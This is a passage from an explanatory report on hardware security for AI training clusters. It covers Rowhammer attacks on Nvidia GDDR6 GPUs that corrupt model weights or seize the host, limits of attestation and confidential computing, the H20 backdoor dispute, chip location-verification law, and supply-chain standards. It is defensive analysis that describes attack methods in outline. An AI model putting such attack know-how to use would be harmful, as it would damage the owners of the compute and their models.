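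Researchers at the University of Toronto have published three such attacks on Nvidia GPUs with GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation cards. The first, *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), tested four sections, or banks, of the memory in an RTX A6000 and produced eight bit flips. A single flip reduced the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. The flip hit the highest exponent bit of a weight stored as a 16-bit floating-point (FP16) number, which multiplies a small weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655.

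Such a change would be easy to notice during training. In bfloat16, the same bit flip would multiply the weight by 2¹²⁸, and the loss would probably jump or become undefined at the next step. GPUHammer is therefore better evidence that attackers can damage a model than that they can secretly control what it learns.

The second attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), became public in April and gave the attacker much more control. It flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine which parts of memory each program may use. An ordinary program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory. The program copied another program's encryption keys and a language model's weights. It also altered a single branch in the code of cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, which reduced classifiers' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the classifiers' weights would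 not have revealed this change, because the weights stayed the same.

Lin and colleagues went on to take control of the host computer from the GPU, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to certain memory areas that Nvidia's driver uses, and the driver relied on the data there. The researchers confirmed this last stage on two other GPUs, a laptop RTX 3080 and a server L4, but simulated the bit flips because they could not produce any on either GPU. They recommend that the driver check everything it receives from the GPU.

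GPUBreach works only if error correction is off. The researchers found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default. On these cards, error correction uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Disabling unified virtual memory, which gives the GPU and the host processor a shared set of addresses, also stops the attack, but some applications need this feature.

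### What error correction stops

After GPUHammer, Nvidia recommended error correction as the main defence. On the cards in these tests, error correction appears to add eight check bits to every 16 bytes of data. If one bit flips, the GPU can identify and correct it. If two flip, the GPU can detect the error but not correct it. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the GPU changes a fourth bit, reports a successful correction and continues with wrong data.

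*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that produces enough bit flips to exploit this. With error correction off, the attack caused 72,768 to 377,552 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. The paper's headline figure is up to 23,500 times as many flips as in earlier attacks, but that compares its result on an A5000 with GPUHammer's on an A6000. On the A6000, it caused about 7,200 times as many flips as GPUHammer and about 150 times as many as the best attack by another group.

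Most of these flips were isolated, so error correction would have repaired them. In the four banks tested on each card, the researchers found 387 cases of two flips in the same 16 bytes and two cases of three flips. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

The researchers could turn on error correction only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that owned the other three cards didn't offer the option. With it on, a day of hammering caused an average of 23.5 uncorrectable errors per bank, or about one an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. In a large training run, where the machines wait for each other at every step, one stopped GPU usually interrupts the whole job.

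The A6000 also produced one triple bit flip that the GPU reported as corrected. Lin and colleagues used it to take control of the host with both error correction and the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, double flips were also enough to take over the host, because the GPU kept running for up to 10 milliseconds after detecting the error.

| | GPUHammer | GPUBreach | GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with bit flips | A6000 | A6000 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 |
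| Flips per gigabyte, error correction off | 16 | 45 | 72,768–377,552 |
| Most serious effect shown | Ruined accuracy | Control of the host | Control of the host |
| Stopped by error correction | Yes | Yes | Only partly |

### Do the results apply to training GPUs?

The largest training clusters mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor in the same package. GPUThor tested only one HBM card, an A30 with the older HBM2, and caused no bit flips on it. It did not test an H100 or any newer HBM card.

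The type of memory alone doesn't determine whether a card is vulnerable to Rowhammer. The GPUThor paper reports bit flips on every GDDR6 card tested from one family of Nvidia GPUs, but its appendix lists an A10 from that family with none. The A10 also uses GDDR6, according to a security notice from OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing capacity among researchers. Cards with the same type of memory can contain different memory chips with different defences against Rowhammer.

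HBM isn't naturally immune either. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 began to flip after a row was activated about 20,000 times, compared with 4,800 for a type of memory used in phones. Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs have more protection. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with error correction inside the memory chips switch it on automatically. Data-centre GPUs since the A100 can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it. The Toronto group expects this to limit crashes, but not to stop an attack that uses triple flips.

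No one has publicly demonstrated Rowhammer on the GPUs in a typical large cluster, but one negative result on an older card is weak evidence that those GPUs are safe. The risk is clearer for smaller organisations that fine-tune models on workstation cards.

### Settings and tests for GPU memory

Nvidia issued a new security notice about GPUThor on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG summarises Nvidia's advice as switching on error correction, checking that the IOMMU is on and restricting devices, reviewing who shares each GPU, and monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets. Nvidia no longer treats error correction as sufficient by itself, and a driver update can't fully fix a weakness in the memory.

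Before training, the owner can check each GPU's error-correction setting and record its error counts. If a GPU's count of corrected errors later rises much faster than its neighbours', the GPU may be under attack or wearing out. GPUThor's preparation took about four days on the A6000, so daily monitoring could reveal the attack in time. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a silent triple flip doesn't trigger the GPU's mechanism for replacing damaged rows.

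An attack can also look like an ordinary fault. Less than 18 hours of hammering caused nine uncorrectable errors in one memory bank of the A6000, after which the card marked itself as eligible for replacement. A team that returned the card might never notice the program responsible, so it is worth checking which jobs ran on a failing GPU before returning it.

The researchers plan to publish GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026. Owners could then run it on a few of their own cards, away from other work. Any bit flips would show that a card is vulnerable, but a card with no flips may still be vulnerable to a different pattern of memory accesses. GPUHammer, for example, found only eight flips on the A6000, which was also vulnerable to a different pattern.

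A model's owner could catch some tampering between training sessions by recording a hash of the weights for each saved copy and checking it before resuming the run. Checking a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, so *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes calculating the hashes on the GPU. During training, a changed hash is not a sign of tampering, because the weights are supposed to change. A GPU under an attacker's control could also report a false hash, and the part of the proposal that would protect the calculation depends on future Intel hardware.

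### How a GPU proves which firmware it runs

Monitoring memory errors won't reveal whether someone replaced a GPU's firmware before delivery. Attestation is meant to do that. The device sends a signed report of the firmware it has loaded, and a program called a verifier compares the report with values from the manufacturer. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), reconstructed the process for Nvidia's H100:

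1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU. A certificate identifies the GPU as genuine, and a chain of further certificates connects it to Nvidia's root certificate.
2. When the GPU starts, code that nobody can change checks the signature on the first piece of firmware. Each stage then checks the next before running it. The GPU also calculates hashes, called measurements, of its firmware and configuration.
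3. The GPU combines its secret with some of these measurements to make a second key for signing reports. The first key signs the second key's certificate.
4. The verifier checks the certificates. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one, and asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate has been revoked.
5. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurement records, and the verifier checks the signature. Verifiers normally include a fresh random number in their request, which has to appear in the report, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
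6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's expected values for that driver and firmware version and compares them with the report. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails.

If the keys are still secret, a valid report shows that it came from a GPU with an Nvidia identity and that the measured firmware matches what Nvidia published. The check would expose altered or outdated firmware, or a counterfeit GPU without a valid key. An owner can run it on thousands of GPUs without opening any, and repeat it whenever a machine restarts. Proposals to verify a chip's location build on the same kind of signed report.

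Attestation can't show that the silicon matches its design, because the hashes cover only firmware and settings, not transistors or wires. A GPU with a Trojan in its multipliers would still have a genuine key, load the correct firmware and produce a valid report. A Trojan in the circuits that calculate the hashes could also hide a change to the firmware.

The expected values also come from Nvidia, so attestation doesn't protect against someone who can get malicious firmware signed and published there. It also doesn't show that genuine firmware is secure. The vulnerable AMI firmware came from its real manufacturer and would have matched the manufacturer's hashes. Finally, the attestation report doesn't cover everything in memory. Eclypsium's altered weights and GPUBreach's altered matrix library were not part of the GPU's firmware, so the GPU could probably still have produced a valid report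 after either attack.

### Roots of trust

Each stage of start-up relies on the stage before it, so the first stage, called the root of trust, needs special protection. On the H100, it is a small security processor whose permanent start-up code checks the processor's own firmware. Some boards add a chip from the manufacturer Microchip that independently checks the same firmware.

Most of this design is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what the security processors do from Nvidia's patents, its open-source drivers and the messages passed between components. Even then, public sources conflicted on which processor produces the attestation report.

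Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their products. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began developing it together in 2022. It is more open to inspection because outsiders can read its design code and run the checks described earlier without the vendor's permission. Those checks don't show that the finished chip contains an unaltered version of the design. To show that, someone would have to compare the Caliptra section of the silicon with its layout, though that section is far smaller than a complete accelerator.

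### Weaknesses in confidential computing

Attestation is also the basis of confidential computing, which is meant to protect a customer's data from whoever operates the server. The host processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the physical one. The GPU sets aside protected memory, and the host processor and GPU exchange encrypted data. This arrangement prevents other devices from directly reading the virtual machine's private memory, and it should also stop a compromised DPU from changing the weights or training data there.

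Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by trying to read about four million locations in the GPU's control area from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error code, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. Nvidia hasn't published what most of those 1,042 locations do, so the researchers could not tell whether any are dangerous.

They then examined six kinds of data transfer between the host processor and the GPU. The driver's commands to the GPU's management processor were encrypted, but much of the accompanying information was not. An attacker who controlled the host could see when commands ran, and might be able to repeat, reorder or omit some. How long larger transfers took could reveal their size. Some signals used to coordinate work and erase memory were also unprotected. The researchers could not assess transfers by Nvidia's CUDA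 software because its code is closed.

These weaknesses mainly expose control information, not weights or training data. But the tests used only one GPU per virtual machine, because the researchers' server did not support confidential computing across multiple GPUs. A training cluster also has to protect the links between GPUs and between servers, which the study did not examine.

Physical attacks are a more serious problem. Nvidia's security model doesn't cover attackers who open the chip package to probe its connections, but TEE.fail, a physical attack on servers, doesn't require opening a chip package. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, it can extract the keys that recent Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can read or alter the protected data while the server continues to report that it is secure.

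The article adds that TEE.fail defeats Nvidia's confidential computing. The keys the article describes belong to the host processor, but Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU's protection depends on the host's. The virtual machine holds the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine doesn't need the GPU's own key.

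Owners who train in their own data centre can limit who opens the servers and record each visit. Customers who rent machines can't do this themselves, and they couldn't tell from a valid attestation report whether someone had copied the server's key.

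## China's backdoor allegation against Nvidia's H20 chip

Attestation is useful only to buyers who trust the manufacturer. China's internet regulator publicly questioned Nvidia's trustworthiness in July 2025, when it told the company to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20, a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator was concerned that someone could locate the chips or switch them off remotely. It did not allege that the H20 miscalculates or changes the models trained on it.

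### A bill to locate exported chips

The United States generally forbids the sale of Nvidia's advanced chips to Chinese companies without a licence, but smugglers have brought many into China through other countries. To counter this smuggling, Senator Tom Cotton proposed the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would oblige the Secretary of Commerce to require location verification on covered chips within 180 days of enactment.

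The original bill did not specify a method. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July amendment, listed several acceptable ones. For example, a company could certify that it kept continuous and secure control of its chips, or it could locate them through a "landmark server".

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how the server method works. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

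*d* ≤ 200*t*/2 = 100*t*.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply after 10 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen, unless someone had copied the chip's secret key to a device nearer the server. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because busy networks also cause delays.

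### The summons and the denial

On 21 July 2025, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and use special signals to control the devices. Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. In it, the regulator said it acted because US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and because American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting materials. It did not name the experts, describe a test or identify a suspicious circuit.

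The first reason is weak evidence against the H20. The Chip Security Act was only a proposal, and its sponsors presumably wanted to require location checks because most exported chips lacked them. But a White House plan published that month recommended using "new and existing location verification features", so the regulator had some grounds for asking which features already existed.

The second reason is partly right. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks on Nvidia's H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H20. The demonstration relied on the GPU's publicly known ability to prove its identity. It shows that an operator can use such a chip to verify its location, but it isn't evidence that the chip secretly reports where it is or has a remote off switch.

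A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a greater threat to Nvidia. The US memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. On 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that any hidden control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. He was also addressing policymakers in Washington, some of whom wanted chip makers to install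 remote off switches.

Reber wrote that product security requires internal testing and independent validation, but he didn't name a laboratory or include test results or design data. Neither side published technical evidence with its claims. A TRT World report that December still described only an accusation and a denial. Nvidia may have given the regulator more information privately.

A week after Reber's post, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. The advice is not evidence that a backdoor exists, since a government that can't check a chip may avoid it without proof. Both sides also had other interests, as China wanted to promote its own chips and Nvidia wanted to keep selling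 in China.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had developed optional location-verification software, which would estimate a GPU's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its newer Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support older generations, including the H20's. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), the resulting service became generally available for free in May 2026. It also monitors GPUs' health and checks their integrity.

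In early November 2026, Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol in the previously optional service to become official Nvidia partners. By default, customers still didn't have to share locations with Nvidia or the US government. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require the service at all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will use it to verify chips' identities and locations during US Commerce Department inspections.

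The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, but reports conflict on what the bill would require. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a press release from another House committee, reported that location verification was mandatory. Both reports could be true if the bill still accepted a company's certification that it controls its chips, as the July 2025 draft did.

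By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but the White House had not endorsed it. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were circulating revised wording for the final bill, so the Act was not yet law and its requirements could still change.

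Supporters of the Chip Security Act reject the claim that it would create a backdoor. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a control that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). A manufacturer could still add either voluntarily. Opponents worry about the location check itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the check could give attackers a new way into the systems that use these chips.

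The H20 dispute lost much of its commercial importance. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was close to zero by August 2026. Both US export controls and China's own restrictions on buyers contributed, so the drop in sales doesn't show that Chinese inspectors found anything.

### Visible software and hidden circuits

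Reber's post distinguished optional software that the user controls from a control hardwired into the chip. The distinction holds because the owner of a cluster can see which programs run on it, record what they send and remove them, but cannot remove a circuit from a chip. If a location tool turns out to be harmful, the owner can uninstall it, although a cloud company that does so may break its agreement with Nvidia.

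A buyer can confirm only that the visible software exists. A chip with a hidden off switch could come with the same optional tool and the same assurances. The buyer could refuse the tool or inspect its code and still have a chip with an undetected switch. Nvidia's distinction explains why a disclosed location check is not a hidden backdoor, but a distrustful buyer also wants to know whether the chip contains anything undisclosed.

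The location tool also requires the chip to prove its identity with a secret key, which depends on circuitry that buyers can't examine. The terms for disclosed software can change, as they did for cloud companies in November 2026. China's regulator could fairly cite that change as a reason for caution, but not as proof of its 2025 allegation, since Nvidia announced the requirement publicly and it concerns software.

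### Inspections that could have found a backdoor

The regulator could have tested the H20 without Nvidia's help. A chip that reports its location has to send that information out of the data centre, most obviously through the server's network connection. Inspectors could run H20 servers for several weeks and record all their traffic with separate equipment. Unexplained messages to an outside address would justify a closer look, even if encryption hid their contents.

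A remote off switch needs a command, a timer or the loss of a regular "keep working" signal to trigger it. Disconnecting some servers from the outside world for several months would reveal any chip that shuts down in that time because its timer ran out or it went too long without the signal.

Other inspections would have needed Nvidia's cooperation:

| Inspection | What Nvidia would have to provide | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
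|---|---|---|---|
| Build the firmware from source code and compare it with the firmware on the chip | Source code and build tools | Tracking or shutdown commands in firmware | Controls in the circuitry |
| Search the design code | Design code and documentation | Unexplained commands, timers and connections | A well-disguised function, or a different design in the finished chip |
| Compare chips with their layout under a microscope | The layout | Many differences between the layout and the silicon | A backdoor already in the layout, or cells that look alike |

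Inspectors would need all three, because each covers a gap left by another. They would also need to choose the chips themselves, from ordinary deliveries, so that Nvidia could not prepare clean samples. Nvidia would be very unlikely to give these files to a government that is promoting competing chips, and US export rules might forbid it. A laboratory in a third country could have done the work instead and published only its methods and findings. Both governments would have had to trust the laboratory, and there is no sign that anyone proposed this arrangement.

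### Why absence is harder to prove

To prove that the H20 has an off switch, an inspector needs to find one command that triggers it. The inspector could publish the command for anyone with an H20 to try, and the result would convince even people who trust neither China's government nor Nvidia.

To prove that no such command exists, the inspector would have to rule out every possible one. Trial and error has no realistic chance of finding a secret 128-bit code or other rare trigger, so the only practical option is to examine the firmware or the circuitry.

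Even a thorough inspection reassures a distrustful buyer less than a trusting one. Suppose a buyer thinks before the inspection that a backdoor exists with probability *p*, and the inspection would find an existing backdoor with probability *q*. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

| Buyer's initial estimate | After a clean inspection, *q* = 30% | After a clean inspection, *q* = 90% |
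|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |

A buyer who initially thought a backdoor was 50% likely would still see a one-in-eleven chance of one after a clean result from an inspection that catches 90% of backdoors. Nobody knows the detection rate, *q*, for a real GPU, because no laboratory has tested its methods on GPUs with known backdoors. A distrustful buyer will probably assume that *q* is low, especially if the vendor chose the inspectors or supplied the documents.

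Finding a hidden function would show what the chip can do, but not why the function is there. A command that disables the chip might be a debugging feature that engineers forgot to remove.

China's regulator has published no working command or suspicious recording. It had already made the allegation public, and a demonstration would have made its case much stronger, so the lack of one is some evidence that it had found nothing by then. This evidence is not strong, because an intelligence agency might keep such a discovery secret to protect its methods or to use the backdoor itself.

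A cluster owner with similar doubts can limit what a backdoor could do without determining whether one exists. If the training machines have no connection to the internet, a chip can't easily report its location or receive a command from outside. Commands could still arrive in a software update or in the training data, and a timer could trigger the backdoor without any command. The owner should also save copies of the model often and store them where another vendor's accelerators could load them and continue the run.

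## What standards and public rules ask of hardware buyers

An owner can disconnect a cluster and keep spare copies of the model without help, but many hardware checks need the vendor's cooperation. Public standards could set out what buyers should check and what vendors should show them. The main US guidance is SP 800-234, in which Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapt the security controls of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to high-performance computers, including those that train AI models. NIST also published the white paper by Rekhi and colleagues that ranked chip designers as the greatest threat. SAFE, the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), is an industry programme of independent firmware reviews. RAND, a US research organisation, defined five levels of security for AI developers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

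All four are voluntary for a private company:

| Guidance | Who acts | Evidence it produces | Does the check come before first use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-234 | The computer's owner or operator | The owner's records and an assessor's findings | Only if the owner decides so |
| NIST's collusion paper | Nobody in particular | None | It contains no check |
| SAFE | The device's vendor and an outside reviewer | A signed public report on a firmware version | It can, if the vendor orders the review before release |
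| RAND's security levels | The AI developer | No public certificate | Measures for buying hardware have to |

The Chip Security Act would be binding if it passed, but it concerns where exported chips are, not whether they contain Trojans.

### NIST's controls for high-performance computers

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) lists short instructions called controls. NIST groups them into baselines for systems where a security failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. SP 800-234 starts from the moderate baseline and adds advice on 60 controls.

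The draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) lists 288 controls. Twelve of them are supply-chain controls, and the draft adds no advice to any of these. The table shows the controls that matter most for tampered hardware. The final version also adapts 60 controls, though its advice may differ in detail.

| Control | Basic requirement | What the draft adds | What could still get through |
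|---|---|---|---|
| SR-10, inspection | Inspect chosen components for tampering | Nothing | Anything the chosen inspection can't detect |
| SR-11, authenticity | Detect counterfeits and keep them out | Nothing | A genuine chip with a Trojan |
| SI-7, integrity | Detect unauthorised changes to software and firmware | A limit to system software and firmware, leaving out what users install | Changes to circuits |
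| CM-8(3), inventory | Detect unauthorised components automatically | Advice to assess hardware through a separate channel or while machines are idle | A Trojan in an authorised chip |
| SC-4, shared resources | Prevent leaks between users | An instruction to clear each user's data from accelerators before the next user | A Trojan that keeps its own copy |

No control in the draft calls for checking silicon for Trojans. The closest is *SR-10 Inspection of Systems or Components*, which lets each organisation decide what to inspect and when. An owner could claim to meet it by examining sample chips under an electron microscope or merely by looking for broken seals. NIST's explanation suggests inspecting after a change in packaging, specifications or factory location.

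An owner can make SR-10 stricter by filling in its blanks with numbers. For example, the policy could require technicians to inspect 59 randomly chosen servers from each large delivery before installing any. If someone had tampered with 5% of the servers in a way the inspection can detect, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%.

*SR-11 Component Authenticity* also tells organisations to report counterfeits to the source or to an outside body such as CISA, which could warn other owners. *Inspection of Systems or Components (SR-10)* lists SR-9, the control on tamper resistance and detection, only in the high baseline. SP 800-234 therefore leaves it out, but a developer worried about sabotage could add it.

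Some of the draft's advice is too lenient for an owner worried about tampering. It suggests that when many machines are identical, scanning one for vulnerabilities may be enough. That scan could find a known flaw that every machine shares, but if an intruder had altered the firmware on one server out of 2,000, scanning one at random would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. Attestation is quick enough to run on every GPU. The draft also accepts unencrypted traffic between servers on a private network, because encryption may not be practical at the network's speed. A tampered switch could then change gradients in transit.

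Other parts suit training clusters well. Guo and colleagues want administrators to reach the management machines through separate networks that ordinary users can't access. Nvidia gives owners the same advice for protecting management controllers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that long jobs may outlast the deadline for installing security updates. The owner should install firmware updates and repeat the attestation just before starting a training run that will take months.

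NIST wrote its draft SP 800-234 under a law on the security of US federal agencies' systems. The draft doesn't bind private companies, though a customer could require the same controls in a contract. Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026) advises owners to verify GPUs' authenticity and firmware on receipt, and to map firmware and hardware controls to SP 800-234. The advice is sensible, but the draft contains no such check for GPUs, and the article promotes Eclypsium's products.

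### Who could defeat which check

The June 2025 white paper by Rekhi and colleagues describes a method for deciding which stages of chip production to secure. The analyst identifies the attacker's aim, the threat, the stages where an attack is possible and the people who might work together, then weighs the cost of securing each stage. The paper ranks groups of attackers by the threat they pose but does not identify which checks each group could defeat.

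Rekhi and colleagues' explanation of why collusion is dangerous is incomplete. They reason that more colluders will insert more Trojans, making it more likely that at least one goes undetected. But inserting more Trojans can also work against the attacker, because a buyer who finds any of them can reject the chip. Suppose each Trojan independently has a 90% chance of escaping detection. With three Trojans, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, but the chance that all three escape is only 0.9³, or 73%, compared with 90% for a single Trojan.

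Collusion is more dangerous because people who should check each other's work may stop doing so. The evidence on each check suggests who would have to take part:

| Check | Smallest group that could falsify it |
|---|---|
| The vendor reviews its own design code | The engineer who adds the Trojan and the reviewer |
| An outside laboratory reviews the code, and the foundry confirms the layout's hash | The vendor and the foundry |
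| An outside laboratory compares finished chips with the reviewed layout | The laboratory and whoever altered the chips |
| Each GPU attests to its firmware | The vendor |
| The owner repeats calculations on another vendor's chips | Both vendors, with Trojans that make the same errors |

A well-hidden Trojan could escape some of these checks without collusion, as Dorschel and colleagues showed with lookalike cells. Comparing results from different vendors' chips is the hardest check to fake, even if one foundry makes both chips, because two different designs would have to go wrong in the same way. The comparison only helps if the Trojan acts during a calculation the owner repeats.

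NIST plans to extend the collusion analysis to chips assembled from several pieces of silicon. That would make the analysis more relevant to AI accelerators, which are built this way.

NIST is also working on traceability, a record of where a chip and its parts came from. In workshop slides, NIST (2026) lists a trial with hyperscalers (the largest data-centre operators) and chip companies among its goals for 2028–2029. The trial would estimate the added cost and test different ways of judging trust from the records. Another goal is to identify the minimum data that customers need. Such records might help an owner notice a substituted die or an unexpected supplier, but they would not reveal a Trojan that a legitimate designer added, because every entry would be true.

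### Independent firmware reviews

Microsoft and Google set up SAFE with the Open Compute Project so that many customers could rely on one security audit of a component. Before then, data-centre operators already paid for such audits, but according to Microsoft, usually only the operator that arranged an audit got assurance from it.

The device's vendor chooses an approved reviewer, and the two agree on what the review will cover. The vendor fixes the problems the reviewer finds, and the reviewer checks the fixes before issuing the final reports. A vendor can start the review before releasing a device, and a customer can request one. Every production version of the firmware is supposed to be reviewed.

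A review can have one of three scopes. In the first, reviewers read the source code of the permanent start-up code and the updatable firmware, looking for problems such as built-in passwords, leftover debugging access and ways around secure boot. The second focuses on attestation and on the boundaries between protected and unprotected parts of the device. The third covers physical attacks, such as glitches that briefly disturb a chip to make it skip a security check. The scope can differ between parts of the same chip.

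Reviewers also describe sensitive functions in the firmware, including remote management and remote control. Such a review could have answered part of China's question about the H20, because the description should include any shutdown command in the firmware. It would not include a shutdown circuit, and SAFE does not require anyone to compare the silicon with its layout.

The public report from a SAFE review identifies the firmware by its hash and lists each vulnerability with a severity score. Before training, an owner can compare that hash with the hash of the firmware on delivered machines. If they match, an outside reviewer has examined that version, but this doesn't mean the reviewer approved it. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that a SAFE review has no pass or fail result. The owner therefore has to read the report's scope and list of vulnerabilities.

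The list may also be incomplete, because a vendor can withhold findings that take a long time to fix, typically for up to 90 days. If the owner started a 90-day training run on the day the report came out, a known vulnerability could stay secret for the whole run. The detailed report goes only to the vendor and will probably remain confidential, though a large customer could ask to see it before signing a contract.

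Because the vendor chooses the reviewer, the reviewer has a reason to be lenient. The Open Compute Project tries to counter this by approving reviewers itself, based mainly on their sample reports. It bars them from reviewing a company that controls them, and can withdraw its approval at any time. It also expects them to justify a conclusion that a vulnerability probably doesn't exist, which it says takes much more work than showing that one does.

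SAFE reviewers are supposed to follow a separate Open Compute Project document on threats. According to *Setting the Security Standard* (Lagar-Cavilla, 2022), that document leaves supply-chain attacks "mostly" out of scope. SAFE is therefore better at finding weaknesses in genuine products than at finding altered products. In one published SAFE review, the security firm NCC Group examined the start-up code and firmware of Caliptra, the open-source root of trust. The review gives buyers independent evidence about Caliptra's code, but not about the finished chip.

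### RAND's security levels

Each of the five levels describes the kind of attacker a developer could withstand. Level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs, and SL3 covers more advanced criminal groups and insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says SL5 could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. An attacker who can insert a Trojan into a new accelerator is probably nearer the top of this scale, although a single insider at the foundry might be able to do it.

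The levels were first designed to protect model weights, chiefly from theft, so they are more relevant to a Trojan that leaks weights than to one that changes what a model learns. A later proposal by the team that developed the levels, published by the Washington think tank IFP, also aims to prevent malicious modification and sabotage. It includes hardware security among the areas a national programme should work on.

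Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists the supply-chain attack routes that the RAND report identified: the equipment and services a developer uses, outside code, and vendors with access to information. A cluster owner is exposed to all of them, because even a GPU that arrives clean runs the vendor's software.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies similar levels to a developer's research secrets, with supply-chain assurance beginning at the third level. The top two levels could require separate, compartmentalised supply chains, and some of their measures might take years and need government support. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* likewise starts with requirements that developers must begin planning for years in advance, including hardware procurement. Once servers arrive, a developer can still test them but can no longer choose who designs and makes the chips.

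RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 facilities built around purpose-made parts with as few features as possible, which makes the circuits easier to verify. The most critical parts would be verified with formal methods. But these facilities would run fixed software with limited connectivity, which suits a finished model better than a training run, where developers change their programs and may need to fix problems quickly. A training cluster could still use small, formally verified components for its root of trust and network controls.

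### What AI developers disclose

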